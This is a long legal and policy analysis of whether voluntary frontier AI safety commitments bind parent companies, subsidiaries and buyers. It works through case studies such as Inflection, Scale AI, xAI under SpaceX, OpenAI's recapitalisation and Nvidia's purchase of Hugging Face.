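English and American courts will generally not treat an agreement as a contract if the parties made clear that it was not legally binding, or if one side gave nothing in exchange. Both problems seem to apply to the White House commitments. The White House called them voluntary and set no terms for enforcing them. *Take no comfort in Big Tech's commitment to responsible AI* (2023), an opinion piece in the Press Herald, criticized the July document for having no letterhead or date. A contract doesn't need a letterhead, but people who expect to rely on one in court usually want a signed and dated copy. The government also promised the companies nothing in return, not even a delay in regulation, since it was already preparing an executive order.

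American courts sometimes enforce a promise made for nothing in return if someone reasonably relied on it and would otherwise suffer a loss. It is hard to name anyone in that position here. The Seoul commitments have the same weaknesses. The EU Code does have signed forms, but the Commission considers that the Code imposes no obligations.

A parent company's loosely worded assurance about a subsidiary may not be legally enforceable. In the English case *Kleinwort Benson v Malaysia Mining Corporation* (1989), a parent company had written to a bank that it was "our policy" to ensure that its subsidiary could always meet its debts to the bank. The bank lent millions, the subsidiary collapsed, and the parent refused to pay. The Court of Appeal sided with the parent because the letter described its policy at the time and did not promise that the policy would stay the same. A government would probably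 do no better at enforcing commitments that companies merely "intend" to keep in force.

If a court did find a contract, it would still have to decide which companies were parties to it. An officer can bind a company with real authority from that company, or with what lawyers call apparent authority, where the company's own behaviour led outsiders reasonably to believe that the officer had real authority. Without real authority, LabCo's chief executive could commit HoldCo only if HoldCo itself had created that belief, for example by sending the executive to a ceremony to speak for the group.

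A company can also adopt a promise after it is made, by publicising it or accepting its benefits while knowing what it says. Amazon, for example, has reported on its progress under the White House commitments, so it hardly matters whether Adam Selipsky, who ran only the cloud business, had authority to speak for the whole company in July 2023.

Some executives hold posts at both a parent and its subsidiary, as Sundar Pichai does at Alphabet and Google. In *Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court noted that courts generally presume such people are wearing their "subsidiary hats" when they act for the subsidiary. A promise that Pichai made as head of Google would therefore probably not commit Alphabet, unless he or Alphabet indicated that he was speaking for both.

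A parent can promise that its subsidiary will do something, but this binds only the parent. The standard wording in American contracts is that HoldCo "shall cause" its subsidiaries to act, and in English ones that it "shall procure" that they do. For the promise to bind AppCo as well, AppCo would have to agree itself or authorize HoldCo to sign for it. Neither the White House nor the Seoul text has any "shall cause" wording.

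### Broken promises under US consumer law

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, and a company can violate it without having made a contract. To prove deception, the FTC must show that the company made a representation, that the representation was likely to mislead customers acting reasonably, and that it was material, meaning likely to affect their choices (*Federal Trade Commission v. On Point Capital Partners LLC*, Eleventh Circuit, 2021).

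Four days after the first White House announcement, the law firm Kelley Drye argued in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023) that the FTC could enforce the commitments and probably would. Senior officials had affirmed them in public, and Microsoft, Google and OpenAI had repeated them on their own websites. The FTC had already brought numerous cases against companies that falsely claimed to comply with Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two voluntary schemes for moving Europeans' personal data to the US. It had also challenged false claims to follow the advertising industry's own rules. The firm added that the states have almost identical powers.

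Other commentators agreed that Section 5 could apply. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* said that failing to keep the commitments "could expose" the companies to FTC action. Nonnecke (2023), in *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer*, wrote that the promised tests and reports would produce extensive documents, which the agency could use as evidence.

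The first element is easy to show because the companies made representations, and a statement on a website at least has an identifiable publisher. The third, materiality, is probably not a great obstacle either, because the FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception presumes that express claims, and claims about safety, matter to consumers. The difficulty is showing that anyone was misled. A company that promised to publish test results and published none has a clear problem, but it is much harder to show that a company broke a promise to "prioritize" research on social risks. Kelley Drye concedes that the text leaves the companies wiggle room. It also concedes that most of the FTC's privacy cases ended in settlements, so courts have seldom ruled on the agency's approach.

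The privacy schemes were also easier to police because companies claimed to be complying already. A company that claims to comply with Privacy Shield and doesn't is making a false statement. If a company sincerely promised in 2023 to test its future models and stopped in 2026, its promise was honest when made. The FTC would do better to rely on the company's later statements, such as a 2026 web page that still claims it is keeping the commitments.

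In 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a proposed policy statement that applies Section 5 to developers whose AI systems pursue undisclosed objectives different from those users reasonably expect (Inside Privacy, *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy*). The statement could conflict with a company's voluntary commitments, though it has little to do with testing for dangerous capabilities. For example, a developer that adjusted its model's answers to reduce bias, in line with its White House commitment, might deceive users by not telling them. Arnold & Porter expects companies to face uncertainty in reconciling the FTC's theory with state law and their own responsible-AI commitments (*FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption*, 2026).

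None of the 2023 commentaries discusses which company in a group has made the promise. The FTC's method suggests an answer, because it considers the "net impression" a statement leaves, which Kelley Drye describes as the message conveyed "to an ordinary consumer (not to a contracts lawyer)". Suppose LabCo writes on the group's website that "Hold tests its frontier models before release", and AppCo then sells an untested model called Hold Chat. Customers could reasonably think the promise covered Hold Chat, although LabCo made the promise and AppCo sold the model. If AppCo sold the model under its own name, the FTC's case would be much weaker.

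Consumer law therefore gives more support than contract law to the view that a promise covers everything sold under the brand. The FTC can also measure what the public understands by a brand. In the *On Point* case, it commissioned a survey of visitors to the company's websites. A similar survey could show whether people who read that "Google" tests its frontier models assume that this includes Waymo's models.

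### When related companies answer for each other

Courts can hold several companies responsible for one deception if they ran their businesses as a "common enterprise". On Point's websites, including DMV.com, appeared to offer services such as renewing a driving licence, but customers who paid received a guide made from public information. The FTC sued six people and 54 companies, some of which belonged to an investor group, Dragon Global. Through one of these companies, the group held about 28 per cent of On Point's holding company.

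The Eleventh Circuit adopted the Sixth Circuit's test, under which courts ask whether the structure and pattern of the business reveal a common enterprise or "a maze of integrated business entities". They consider whether the companies were under common control, shared offices and staff, mixed their funds and coordinated their advertising. Dragon Global's three partners were On Point's chief executive, chairman and chief financial officer. Dragon Global argued that investors commonly behave this way, but the judges said this did not make its control "any less real". They upheld a preliminary order that barred Dragon Global, among others, from misrepresenting its services.

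However, the judges were reviewing an early order based on evidence from January 2020. By the time they ruled, the trial court had considered more evidence and decided that Dragon Global was not part of a common enterprise with On Point. Overlapping leadership and a large shareholding were evidently not enough to establish one.

Members of a common enterprise are liable for each other's unlawful acts, according to a Ninth Circuit judgment reproduced by FindLaw. If LabCo deceived the public about its testing, the FTC might therefore be able to hold HoldCo or AppCo liable too. Some of the factors for a common enterprise would be easy to show, because many honest technology groups share offices, staff and bank accounts.

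The doctrine does not broaden what was promised. If LabCo promised only to test LabCo's models, and tested them, it deceived nobody, and there is no unlawful act for AppCo to share liability for. The FTC would first have to show that the public understood the promise to cover AppCo's models. Even if the FTC won, the remedy might be modest. Since a 2021 Supreme Court ruling, it can still go straight to federal court for an order to stop, but it cannot get refunds in this kind of case without first taking the company through its own administrative proceedings.

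### What happens when someone buys the signatory

Company law treats a purchase differently depending on what the buyer acquires. The table uses the invented group again. NewCo, an AI developer, has made a promise, assumed for now to be binding, and HoldCo then takes over its business in one of four ways.

| Deal | What happens to NewCo | Who owes the promise afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| HoldCo merges NewCo into itself | It stops existing | HoldCo |
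| HoldCo buys NewCo's shares | It continues as a subsidiary | NewCo |
| HoldCo buys NewCo's models and computers | It continues, perhaps as an empty shell | NewCo, with some exceptions |
| HoldCo licenses NewCo's models and hires its staff | It continues with whatever is left | NewCo |

In a merger, the surviving company takes on all the duties of the one that disappears. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, provides for this by statute. If NewCo makes a promise about "our frontier models" and then merges into HoldCo, those words could cover every model HoldCo makes, even if HoldCo is a much larger company. However, a court might well limit the promise to the business that came from NewCo.

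In many deals that newspapers call mergers, the buyer creates a new subsidiary that merges into the target, and the target survives under its new owner. As in a share purchase, the target's promises remain its own and do not pass to the buyer.

In an asset purchase, the buyer generally takes on only the obligations it agrees to. American courts make exceptions if the deal is effectively a merger, if the buyer is merely a continuation of the seller, or if the parties arranged the sale to escape the seller's debts. Courts usually treat the buyer as a continuation only if both companies have the same owners, so this exception seldom applies to an unrelated buyer. A deal in which the buyer licenses the seller's models and hires many of its staff is even harder to challenge, because the seller still exists and owns its models.

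The promise can thus stay with NewCo while its former researchers do the same work for a buyer that never made the promise. These rules do not transfer a commitment that was never legally binding. They only indicate which company would hold it if it were binding.

### The WhatsApp letter

The FTC has taken a stricter view of purchases in consumer law, at least for privacy. In February 2014, Facebook announced that it would buy WhatsApp, which had promised its users more privacy than Facebook offered. Blank Rome's *FTC Letter is a Reminder for All M&A Deals* describes the deal as a stock purchase. On 10 April, Jessica Rich (2014), the director of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, warned both companies in a letter that "regardless of the acquisition, WhatsApp must continue to honor these promises to consumers", according to the FTC's press release.

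That followed from ordinary company law, because WhatsApp would be the same company after the sale. Rich went further and warned that both companies could be violating Section 5 if WhatsApp broke its promises. One reason was probably that Facebook, like WhatsApp, had told consumers that WhatsApp would keep its privacy practices after any acquisition. Facebook was also under an FTC order from an earlier privacy case.

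The letter was a staff warning, not a ruling, so it shows how the agency would argue but not that it would win. The question came up again in 2016, when WhatsApp planned to transfer user data to Facebook for advertising. Two privacy groups complained to the FTC that this broke Section 5. The FTC replied that it would "carefully review" their complaint, according to EPIC (2016), one of the two groups.

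The FTC has applied similar reasoning to a sale of assets. Toysmart, an online toy shop, had promised never to share its customers' information with third parties, but it went bankrupt in 2000 and put its customer database up for sale. IAPP's *Keeping Promises* recounts that the FTC sued, arguing that offering the data for sale broke the promise. FTC staff made the general point in a blog post, which Smith, Gambrell & Russell's *FTC Cautions on Use of Consumer Data Following Business Acquisitions* dates to 25 March 2015. The post said that a purchase "doesn't nullify" the privacy promises of the company that was bought, and that a buyer must get customers' permission to change how it uses their data.

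Companies responded by changing their promises. Amazon amended its privacy policy to state that customer information would be among the assets transferred if someone bought the company. According to the IAPP article, The New York Times later checked 99 popular websites and found that 85 had policies allowing them to transfer user data in such a deal. An AI company could just as easily write that its safety commitments end if it is bought.

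The privacy cases may not help with AI safety promises anyway. In those cases, people had already handed over their data on certain terms, and the FTC objects to a company changing the terms afterwards. A safety commitment is mostly about models not yet built. The closer comparison is with data that WhatsApp had yet to collect, for which Rich only recommended letting consumers opt out of changes. By the same reasoning, the buyer of an AI lab could probably drop the lab's commitments for future models if it announced the change clearly. Its legal position would be much weaker if it kept the old commitments on the lab's website and ignored them, or misdescribed the testing of a model that customers were already using.

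### How other voluntary pledges deal with groups

The organisers of several voluntary schemes outside AI safety have written rules for corporate groups, and they have chosen quite different ones.

The UN Global Compact, whose members promise to follow ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption, covers the whole group. Under its *Business application handbook*, a company's commitment applies "to all subsidiaries, local branches and country offices". A subsidiary is any company whose financial and operating decisions the parent can dominate. That test depends on current control, so on the natural reading it includes a company as soon as the parent gains control of it.

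A subsidiary can also join independently of its parent by sending the UN Secretary-General a commitment letter from its own chief executive. The application form asks for ownership, details of subsidiaries and proof of registration. This information would have answered most of the questions about the names on the White House and Seoul lists. If a merger ends a member's separate existence, the Compact removes it from its own list and publishes the reason. Members can leave at any time but must explain why in writing.

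The Compact does not monitor compliance, and a promise covering hundreds of companies is difficult for outsiders to check. Readers may also not know which companies the promise covers, because a subsidiary that hasn't joined separately does not appear on the public list, according to UN Global Compact Network Germany's *Overview of participation options for subsidiaries in the UN Global Compact*.

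RE100, a scheme for companies that promise to use only renewable electricity, has a more exact boundary. The Climate Group's *RE100 Joining Criteria* require companies to join at group level and to include every operation of which the group owns 50 per cent or more. The organisers decide on smaller stakes and franchises case by case. Two member groups that each owned half of a joint venture would therefore both have to count it.

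A subsidiary can join RE100 without its parent only if it has clearly separate branding and uses more than one terawatt-hour of electricity a year. The wording of the criteria is slightly inconsistent, since it first requires "one or both" of these conditions and then joins them with "AND". The Climate Group's *RE100 Technical FAQs* (2025) requires both, together with a degree of independence. Under the same document, a parent that signs cannot leave a division out of its target simply because the division is separate.

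An AI commitment could copy this almost word for word, with a threshold in computing power instead of electricity. The parent would sign for every company it owns at least half of, and a separately branded lab could sign for itself only if it trained models above that threshold.

Companies sign the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation, which became a formal code of conduct under the Digital Services Act in July 2025, for specific services. Each signatory files a "subscription document" with the commitments relevant to its services, according to the European Commission's *Signatories of the 2022 Strengthened Code of Practice on Disinformation*. disinfocode.eu's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* lists Google as a signatory "for Google Advertising, Search and YouTube", and Meta for Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp. Meta's signature therefore explicitly covers Instagram and WhatsApp,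 which it acquired.

In 2022, Microsoft's subscription document included commitments for LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. LinkedIn's later *Subscription Document* names a registered company, LinkedIn Ireland Unlimited Company, as its signatory and "supersedes and replaces in full" what Microsoft had promised on LinkedIn's behalf. Readers can therefore see which company made each promise and that the first has ended. Microsoft has filed a separate document for its search engine, Bing.

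But a company that lists its promises one by one can also withdraw any of them. Agence Europe's *Major platforms scale back their fact-checking commitments* reported that Google, YouTube and LinkedIn dropped their commitments on fact-checking in January 2025. A new service also isn't covered until someone files a document for it. For frontier AI, where the next model matters more than the last, a list of products would go out of date quickly, so a list of the companies covered would be more useful.

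The 2024 Munich election accord, in which technology companies agreed to fight deceptive AI content, leaves unclear whether a parent's signature covers its subsidiaries. Baker McKenzie's *Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* lists both "LinkedIn" and "Microsoft" among the first twenty signatories. This suggests that a parent's name does not include its subsidiaries, though LinkedIn may simply have wanted its own name on the list. But the list has Google without YouTube and Meta without Instagram, and an accord about misleading videos would make little sense if it left both out. The accord's scope sentence, quoted in Redmondmag's *Microsoft, IBM, Meta and More Sign AI Election Pact* (2024), also seems to include these services, since it refers to signatories' "large-scale social or publishing platforms". Naming one subsidiary without explaining why makes the position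 of the others less certain than naming none would have.

### Whether a group-wide reading is fair

Companies that signed under a group's brand also accepted the credit under that brand. If "Google" or "Amazon" had meant one subsidiary, the company could have asked the White House or the British government to correct the list, or said so on its own website. Only the company knew how the group was organised, and it could easily have removed any doubt about what the name covered, so it seems fair to count that doubt against it. This argument does not depend on the commitments being contracts, and it resembles the FTC's approach, which holds a company responsible for the impression it leaves.

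The main argument against extending a promise to the rest of a corporate group is that the other companies did not agree to it. This matters when a subsidiary has outside shareholders, as some of Alphabet's Other Bets do. Its directors have to consider the interests of the whole company, so the parent can't simply commit it to expensive obligations. The governments could also have asked for promises covering whole groups, using wording from the UN Global Compact or RE100, both of which were running years before 2023. The absence of such wording from the AI texts is some evidence that nobody agreed to it.

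The first argument seems stronger for wholly owned subsidiaries that sell under the parent's brand, such as a lab whose models carry the group's name. The second is stronger for a separately branded company with its own investors, and it is close to decisive for a sister company when only a subsidiary has signed. It shows that the existing texts are narrow, but they could have been written more broadly. If the White House had adopted RE100's rule in 2023, Alphabet would have had to sign instead of Google, barring a special exception, and Waymo would have been covered for as long as Alphabet owned at least half of it.

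## Signatories that changed owners or lost their staff, 2024 to 2026

Five signatories have gone through a large corporate change since the White House collected its first commitments. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff, Meta bought almost half of Scale AI, SpaceX bought xAI, OpenAI reorganised itself, and Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face. None of the commitments had a rule for such changes, so the evidence of what happened to the promises comes from the published lists and the little the companies have said since.

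### Inflection after Microsoft hired its staff

On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, two of Inflection's three founders, were joining it to run a new consumer AI division. Most of Inflection's roughly 70 employees followed them. Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, nearly all of it for a non-exclusive licence to its models and the rest for a waiver of legal claims over the hiring, but did not buy the company. Inflection kept its name, its models and its chatbot, Pi, and appointed a new chief executive, who shifted its focus to selling AI to businesses.

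Suleyman had represented Inflection at the White House in July 2023. In May 2024, two months after he left, the company also joined the Seoul commitments. Reid Hoffman, the third founder, supplied the company's supporting statement for the UK government's press release and was also on Microsoft's board.

Inflection's Seoul signature probably never covered a model. Shortly before the deal, the company claimed that its newest model, Inflection-2.5, reached 94 per cent of GPT-4's average performance, but a model has to equal the best to meet the Seoul definition. Without most of its researchers, Inflection was unlikely to close the gap. The Seoul text does not clearly excuse a signatory with no frontier model from publishing a safety framework, and METR still listed Inflection among the companies without one in December 2025.

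The researchers happened to move to another signatory, Microsoft, which had joined both sets of commitments. Any frontier model that Suleyman's division trains is a Microsoft model, so Microsoft's framework applies to it. If Apple, which never signed in Seoul, had hired the same people and licensed the same models, the Seoul commitments would not have covered their work, even though Inflection would still have been listed as a signatory.

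In September 2024 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that the hiring and the licence together amounted to a merger it could review, though it then cleared the deal. A safety commitment could similarly define a signatory's successor as any company that hires most of its research team and licenses its models. The successor would still have to agree to the commitment, but the signatory could promise not to make such a deal with a company that refused.

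Neither Inflection nor Microsoft appears to have said publicly what the deal meant for Inflection's commitments. Inflection is still on the White House and Seoul lists, and it has not signed the EU Code.

### Scale AI after Meta's investment

Scale AI prepares and labels data that other companies use to train their models. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of it. Alexandr Wang, Scale's founder and chief executive, left to lead Meta's new AI lab but kept his seat on Scale's board. Meta's stake reportedly carries no voting rights, and Scale has insisted since the deal that it remains independent.

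Meta's investment in Scale didn't affect Scale's own commitments. Scale had signed the White House commitments in September 2023, and it is not on the Seoul or EU lists. Meta had signed the White House and Seoul commitments.

Meta's promises probably do not extend to Scale either. Its 49 per cent stake falls just short of RE100's threshold. That stake and a Meta employee's seat on Scale's board may give Meta a good deal of influence, but its shares carry no votes, so it would need some other right to direct Scale to meet the SEC's broader test of control. Neither company has disclosed such a right.

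The answer matters little for now because Scale mainly supplies AI developers. But a company that does train frontier models could be part of a deal with the same structure. HoldCo, the parent company in the invented group, could buy 49 per cent of NewCo, hire its chief executive and use its models under licence, and any promise HoldCo had made for its subsidiaries would still not cover NewCo.

Neither Meta nor Scale appears to have mentioned the commitments in connection with the deal. The archived White House list still names both companies.

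### xAI becomes part of SpaceX

When xAI joined the Seoul commitments in May 2024, it was an independent lab owned by Elon Musk and outside investors. In March 2025 it bought X, the social network formerly called Twitter, which Musk also owned. The deal was all-stock and worth $33 billion (Fortune, 2026). By 1 August 2025 xAI had signed the Safety and Security chapter of the EU Code. SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, then bought xAI, including X.

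xAI acquired X Holdings Corp. with effect from 28 March 2025, and SpaceX acquired X.AI Holdings Corp. with effect from 2 February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a draft prospectus that SpaceX filed on 1 June before selling shares to the public. SpaceX calls both deals mergers, but xAI remained a separate company, which Fortune describes as a subsidiary of SpaceX.

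"xAI" may therefore mean at least two companies. SpaceX bought X.AI Holdings Corp., while the safety framework of June 2026 names xAI LLC. If the holding company is now the signatory to the Seoul promise, a reading that covers everything the signatory controls would include its subsidiary X. If xAI LLC is the signatory, X may be only a sister company. The difference would matter if X's own engineers trained a frontier model, but X currently uses xAI's Grok, which the promise covers either way.

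#### Whether the promise should follow Musk

SpaceX accounted for both deals as transactions "between entities under common control", because Musk controlled all the companies before and after. In the FTC's terms, Musk may have been xAI's ultimate parent throughout. In its prospectus, SpaceX expects Musk to control the outcome of shareholder votes even after the share sale. If he could order xAI to test Grok in 2024, he still can, and it would be odd if moving the company between his businesses had weakened xAI's promise.

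Under this argument, however, the old promise still applies to xAI but not to Musk's other companies, because he did not make it personally. SpaceX's charter allows him to own businesses that compete with SpaceX, so he could start another AI lab that neither xAI nor SpaceX controlled.

SpaceX has also complained about governments that treat Musk's companies as one. In August 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court froze the Brazilian assets of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, over X's alleged breaches of the law. SpaceX did not own X at the time, and it warns investors in its prospectus that governments may again act against it because of events at "businesses that are affiliated with" its directors or shareholders. SpaceX would presumably also object to being held to a sister company's promises.

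#### What SpaceX has said

Neither SpaceX nor X appears to have publicly acknowledged xAI's Seoul or EU commitments. The prospectus cites the EU's AI Act and the frontier AI laws of California and New York as examples of AI regulation, but it does not mention the Code that xAI had signed to show compliance with part of the AI Act. It also lists "unexpected obligations" as a risk of acquiring businesses, giving litigation, regulatory compliance, environmental liabilities and contractual disputes as examples.

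This omission is only weak evidence that SpaceX rejects the commitments. A prospectus lists risks that could cost investors money, and breaking a voluntary promise may cost them nothing. SpaceX does warn, in its discussion of Starlink, that failing to keep its published statements about personal data could lead to enforcement action.

The best evidence that anyone in the group still accepts the commitments is that xAI, the subsidiary, revised its safety framework in June 2026, four months after the purchase, and took some of its terms from the Code. SpaceX, meanwhile, had not finished integrating xAI. The prospectus says that the company is putting in place a management team, controls and procedures suitable for a larger organisation, and that many of these steps "are not yet complete".

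xAI had also lost many of the people who built it. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* reported on a letter from SOC Investment Group, which complained that the prospectus left out the departure of xAI's co-founders after the deal. The letter also cited a post from March in which Musk wrote that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". The group's concern was whether SpaceX had overvalued xAI in its accounts. For the Seoul commitments, which require signatories to assign roles and responsibilities for safety, the departures raise the question of who now has those roles, but the list of signatories has no place for that information.

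SpaceX also often refers to "our AI segment" where a regulator would need the name of a company, since a segment cannot sign a commitment or pay a fine. For example, it says an Irish inquiry is examining whether the AI segment has complied with EU data protection law. The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026), a Reuters story about an earlier version of the prospectus, noted that it was unclear whether regulators might shut all of SpaceX or only xAI out of some markets. Neither company immediately responded to Reuters.

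#### Three names in six months

On 6 May 2026 Musk wrote on X that xAI would be "dissolved as a separate company" and become "SpaceXAI, the AI products from SpaceX". A statement on xAI's website that day already used the new name, according to *Musk says xAI to no longer operate as separate company* (China Daily, 2026). The xAI account on X announced the official change on 6 July. *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (Moon, 2026) reported that X had come under the same brand and that official filings did not yet show the new name. *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (Chu, 2026) reported that Musk said on 4 October the name would change again, to SpaceXSI, after President Trump called for people to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

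Renaming a company doesn't change its promises, but dissolving it might. If xAI LLC merges into SpaceX, its obligations pass to SpaceX. If SpaceX instead takes over the staff and models and then closes xAI LLC, the promises may stay with a company that no longer exists. Musk's post is consistent with either. The June framework still named xAI LLC a month later, so Musk had probably announced a plan that had not yet been carried out.

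The 9 September 2026 version of the EU Code's signatory list on the European Commission's website still names "xAI" for the Safety and Security chapter and does not mention SpaceX or X. The name was two months out of date, which matters little if the same company is still the provider. But if SpaceX now develops Grok and sells it in Europe under a SpaceX brand, there is a good argument that SpaceX has become the provider under the AI Act.

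SpaceX would then have all the Act's duties for Grok, but it could not rely on xAI's signature to show that it was meeting them. A SpaceX executive could fix this by signing the Code's form and emailing it to the AI Office. The change of provider would also affect the maximum fine, because even if the limit depends on the provider's own turnover and not the group's, that turnover would now include revenue from rockets and satellites as well as AI.

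### The names in the US agreements of spring 2026

SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, but between March and May US officials and journalists used both names in connection with new agreements.

| Document | Date | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge on electricity costs | March 2026 | xAI |
| Agreement on testing models before release | May 2026 | xAI |
| Pentagon agreement on classified systems | By 5 May 2026 | SpaceX |
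| Safety framework | June 2026 | xAI LLC |
| EU Code's list of signatories | 9 September 2026 | xAI |

In the first of these, the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, seven companies promised to pay for the new power generation their data centres need, so that households would not have to. The White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* lists xAI among the seven and includes a statement from it. But the detailed promise came from Gwynne Shotwell, the president of SpaceX, who said that "xAI will therefore commit to develop 1.2 gigawatts of power" for its supercomputer.

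Shotwell, an officer of SpaceX, was announcing what its subsidiary xAI would do. She also said "we will take extensive additional steps" to reduce electricity costs, and "we" could mean SpaceX, xAI or both. If xAI failed to build the power supply, people in Memphis could fairly blame either company, at least politically. Nobody at SpaceX appears to have spoken for xAI in the same way about the Seoul commitments.

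The two agreements in May were about the models themselves. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reported that Google, Microsoft and "Elon Musk's xAI" would let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate new models before release. The article lists "SpaceX" among companies that had agreed to let the Pentagon use their models in classified systems. It also lists "Amazon Web Services", Amazon's cloud business, where most earlier lists have "Amazon".

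A plausible explanation for the two names is that the lab is the part of the group that can give testers early access to a model, while the Pentagon may have wanted an agreement with an established contractor. SpaceX's prospectus attributes about a fifth of its 2025 revenue to US federal agencies. Alternatively, the journalist may have been following different press statements, and each agreement may define its parties properly.

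If the names are accurate, the subsidiary, xAI, agreed to safety testing, while its parent, SpaceX, agreed to supply models to the military. If SpaceX trained a model outside xAI, the Pentagon could use it under SpaceX's agreement, but the testing agreement might not cover it. Musk announced xAI's dissolution the day after the article appeared, so the testing agreement may soon need a new party.

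### When a signatory's group buys another developer

Nvidia and SpaceX have each bought, or agreed to buy, a company that had signed none of the commitments. Nvidia is itself a signatory, while SpaceX is only the parent company of a signatory.

#### Nvidia and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs the best-known website for publishing and downloading AI models. On 3 September 2026, Nvidia confirmed it was buying the company for $12.93 billion and promised to keep it open, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn and promises to leave it open* (2026). Nvidia joined the White House commitments in 2023 and the Seoul commitments in February 2025, but neither company has signed the EU Code.

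If Nvidia's Seoul promise extends to everything the company controls, it will cover Hugging Face's own models once the purchase is complete. If "Nvidia" means only the listed company, or everything that trades under the Nvidia brand, the promise won't cover those models as long as Hugging Face remains a separate company with its own name.

This matters little for now, because the models that Hugging Face trains itself are mostly small, and some are meant to run on a laptop or phone. Other developers upload the models that could be dangerous, and those are not "their" models in the sense of the Seoul text, whether "their" refers to Nvidia or to Hugging Face. The European Commission takes a similar view in its guidelines, which treat the developer that uploads a model to a public repository as its provider, rather than the company running the repository.

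As the owner of Hugging Face, Nvidia will still be able to remove a model or require a safety report before hosting one above a certain size. The promise to keep the site open makes this less likely, although a rule for the few most capable models would leave it open to almost everyone else. Nvidia does not appear to have said whether its safety commitments or its *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* will apply to Hugging Face.

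#### SpaceX and Cursor

Anysphere makes Cursor, a program that helps people write software with AI. In its June prospectus, SpaceX described a collaboration with Cursor and a "potential acquisition". A later headline, on the web page of MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's article *SpaceX Warns Probes Into xAI Could Limit Market Access*, gives the price as $60 billion in stock. By 28 August, OpenAI was treating the purchase as fact in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026).

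If SpaceX owns Cursor directly, Cursor is xAI's sister company. None of the three readings of the Seoul text would then cover Cursor's models, because Cursor is not the named organisation, does not trade as xAI, and is not controlled by xAI. The EU signature would not cover them either, because it belongs to xAI as a provider and Cursor would be a different provider. This would change if SpaceX made Cursor a subsidiary of xAI or merged the two, though customers might notice no difference.

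A signature by SpaceX could have settled this in advance. The prospectus defines "SpaceX" to include its consolidated subsidiaries, unless the context requires otherwise. If a SpaceX promise to test its frontier models used that definition, it would cover xAI and Cursor, and probably any other developer SpaceX bought while the promise lasted.

In October 2025, Cursor introduced Composer, a coding model it had trained itself. Whether a coding model counts as general-purpose is debatable, but the British government added Magic, a start-up that also makes AI for coding, to the Seoul list, so it evidently did not think that specialising in code put a developer outside the commitments. Whether Composer is capable enough to count as frontier AI is a separate question.

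The purchase also affects the models from other developers that Cursor offers, including OpenAI's, which OpenAI tests under its own safety policy. In its August statement, OpenAI said it intended to end Cursor's access to its models and proposed 12 November as the date. Customers using an OpenAI model would then have to choose another, perhaps one made by Cursor or xAI. A change of owner can therefore move users from a model that a signatory has promised to test to one that nobody has promised to test, even though no company has broken or withdrawn a promise.

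SpaceX and Cursor do not appear to have made any public statement about whether xAI's commitments or framework apply to Cursor.

### OpenAI's recapitalisation

OpenAI changed its structure on 28 October 2025 without being sold. The non-profit at its head became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business below it became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The Foundation received about 26 per cent of the Group, Microsoft about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors the rest. The Foundation keeps control because it can appoint and remove the Group's directors.

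By the time it reorganised, the company had joined the White House commitments, the Seoul commitments and the EU Code as "OpenAI". The public lists don't show whether the non-profit or the business made each promise. OpenAI doesn't appear to have clarified this when it reorganised, and it still publishes its frameworks simply as OpenAI.

The business is more likely than the non-profit to have made the promise, since it trained and sold the models. Its promise would normally pass to the new business if the two merged. The same is true if the old business converted to another legal form, since Delaware law treats a converted company as the same company. If the non-profit made the promise, the promise is still its own, because it only changed its name. The Foundation, like HoldCo, could then keep the promise only by using its power over the Group.

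Either way, somebody still holds the promise and can carry it out, so OpenAI's case is simpler than xAI's. But it also shows the weakness of a rule based on ownership. The Foundation owns about a quarter of the Group, so a safety promise by the Foundation with RE100's 50 per cent boundary would leave out every model OpenAI makes. A test based on control would include them, and would keep Microsoft's promises separate from OpenAI's even though Microsoft owns slightly more of the Group than the Foundation does.

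The attorneys general of Delaware and California identified OpenAI's entities far more precisely than the voluntary commitments do. They reviewed the recapitalisation because they supervise charities, and they set conditions for not opposing it. One condition was that the Foundation's safety committee should be able to require safety measures at OpenAI Group, including stopping the release of a model. The conditions therefore identify both the entity that trains the models and the one that can overrule it.

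The EU Code's list of signatories still says "OpenAI", as it did before the change in legal structure. The form that OpenAI signed in 2025 may identify the legal entity, but the Commission has not published it. If that entity has since changed its legal structure, it would be sensible for the AI Office to ask for a new form.

### Whether the texts answered each change

| Type of change | Case | Does the text answer it? | What happened in practice |
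|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and licence move, company stays | Inflection, March 2024 | No | Inflection kept its White House promise and then signed in Seoul. It had published no framework by December 2025. No known statement on what the deal meant for its commitments. |
| Another signatory buys a minority stake | Scale AI, June 2025 | No | Scale kept its own promise, and the list did not change. No known statement from Scale or Meta. |
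| Signatory buys an affiliate | xAI and X, March 2025 | No | xAI signed part of the EU Code a few months later under its own name. No known statement from X. |
| Parent buys the signatory | xAI and SpaceX, February 2026 | No, though the AI Act places duties on whichever company is the provider | xAI updated its framework. The EU list still had "xAI" in September 2026. No known statement from SpaceX. |
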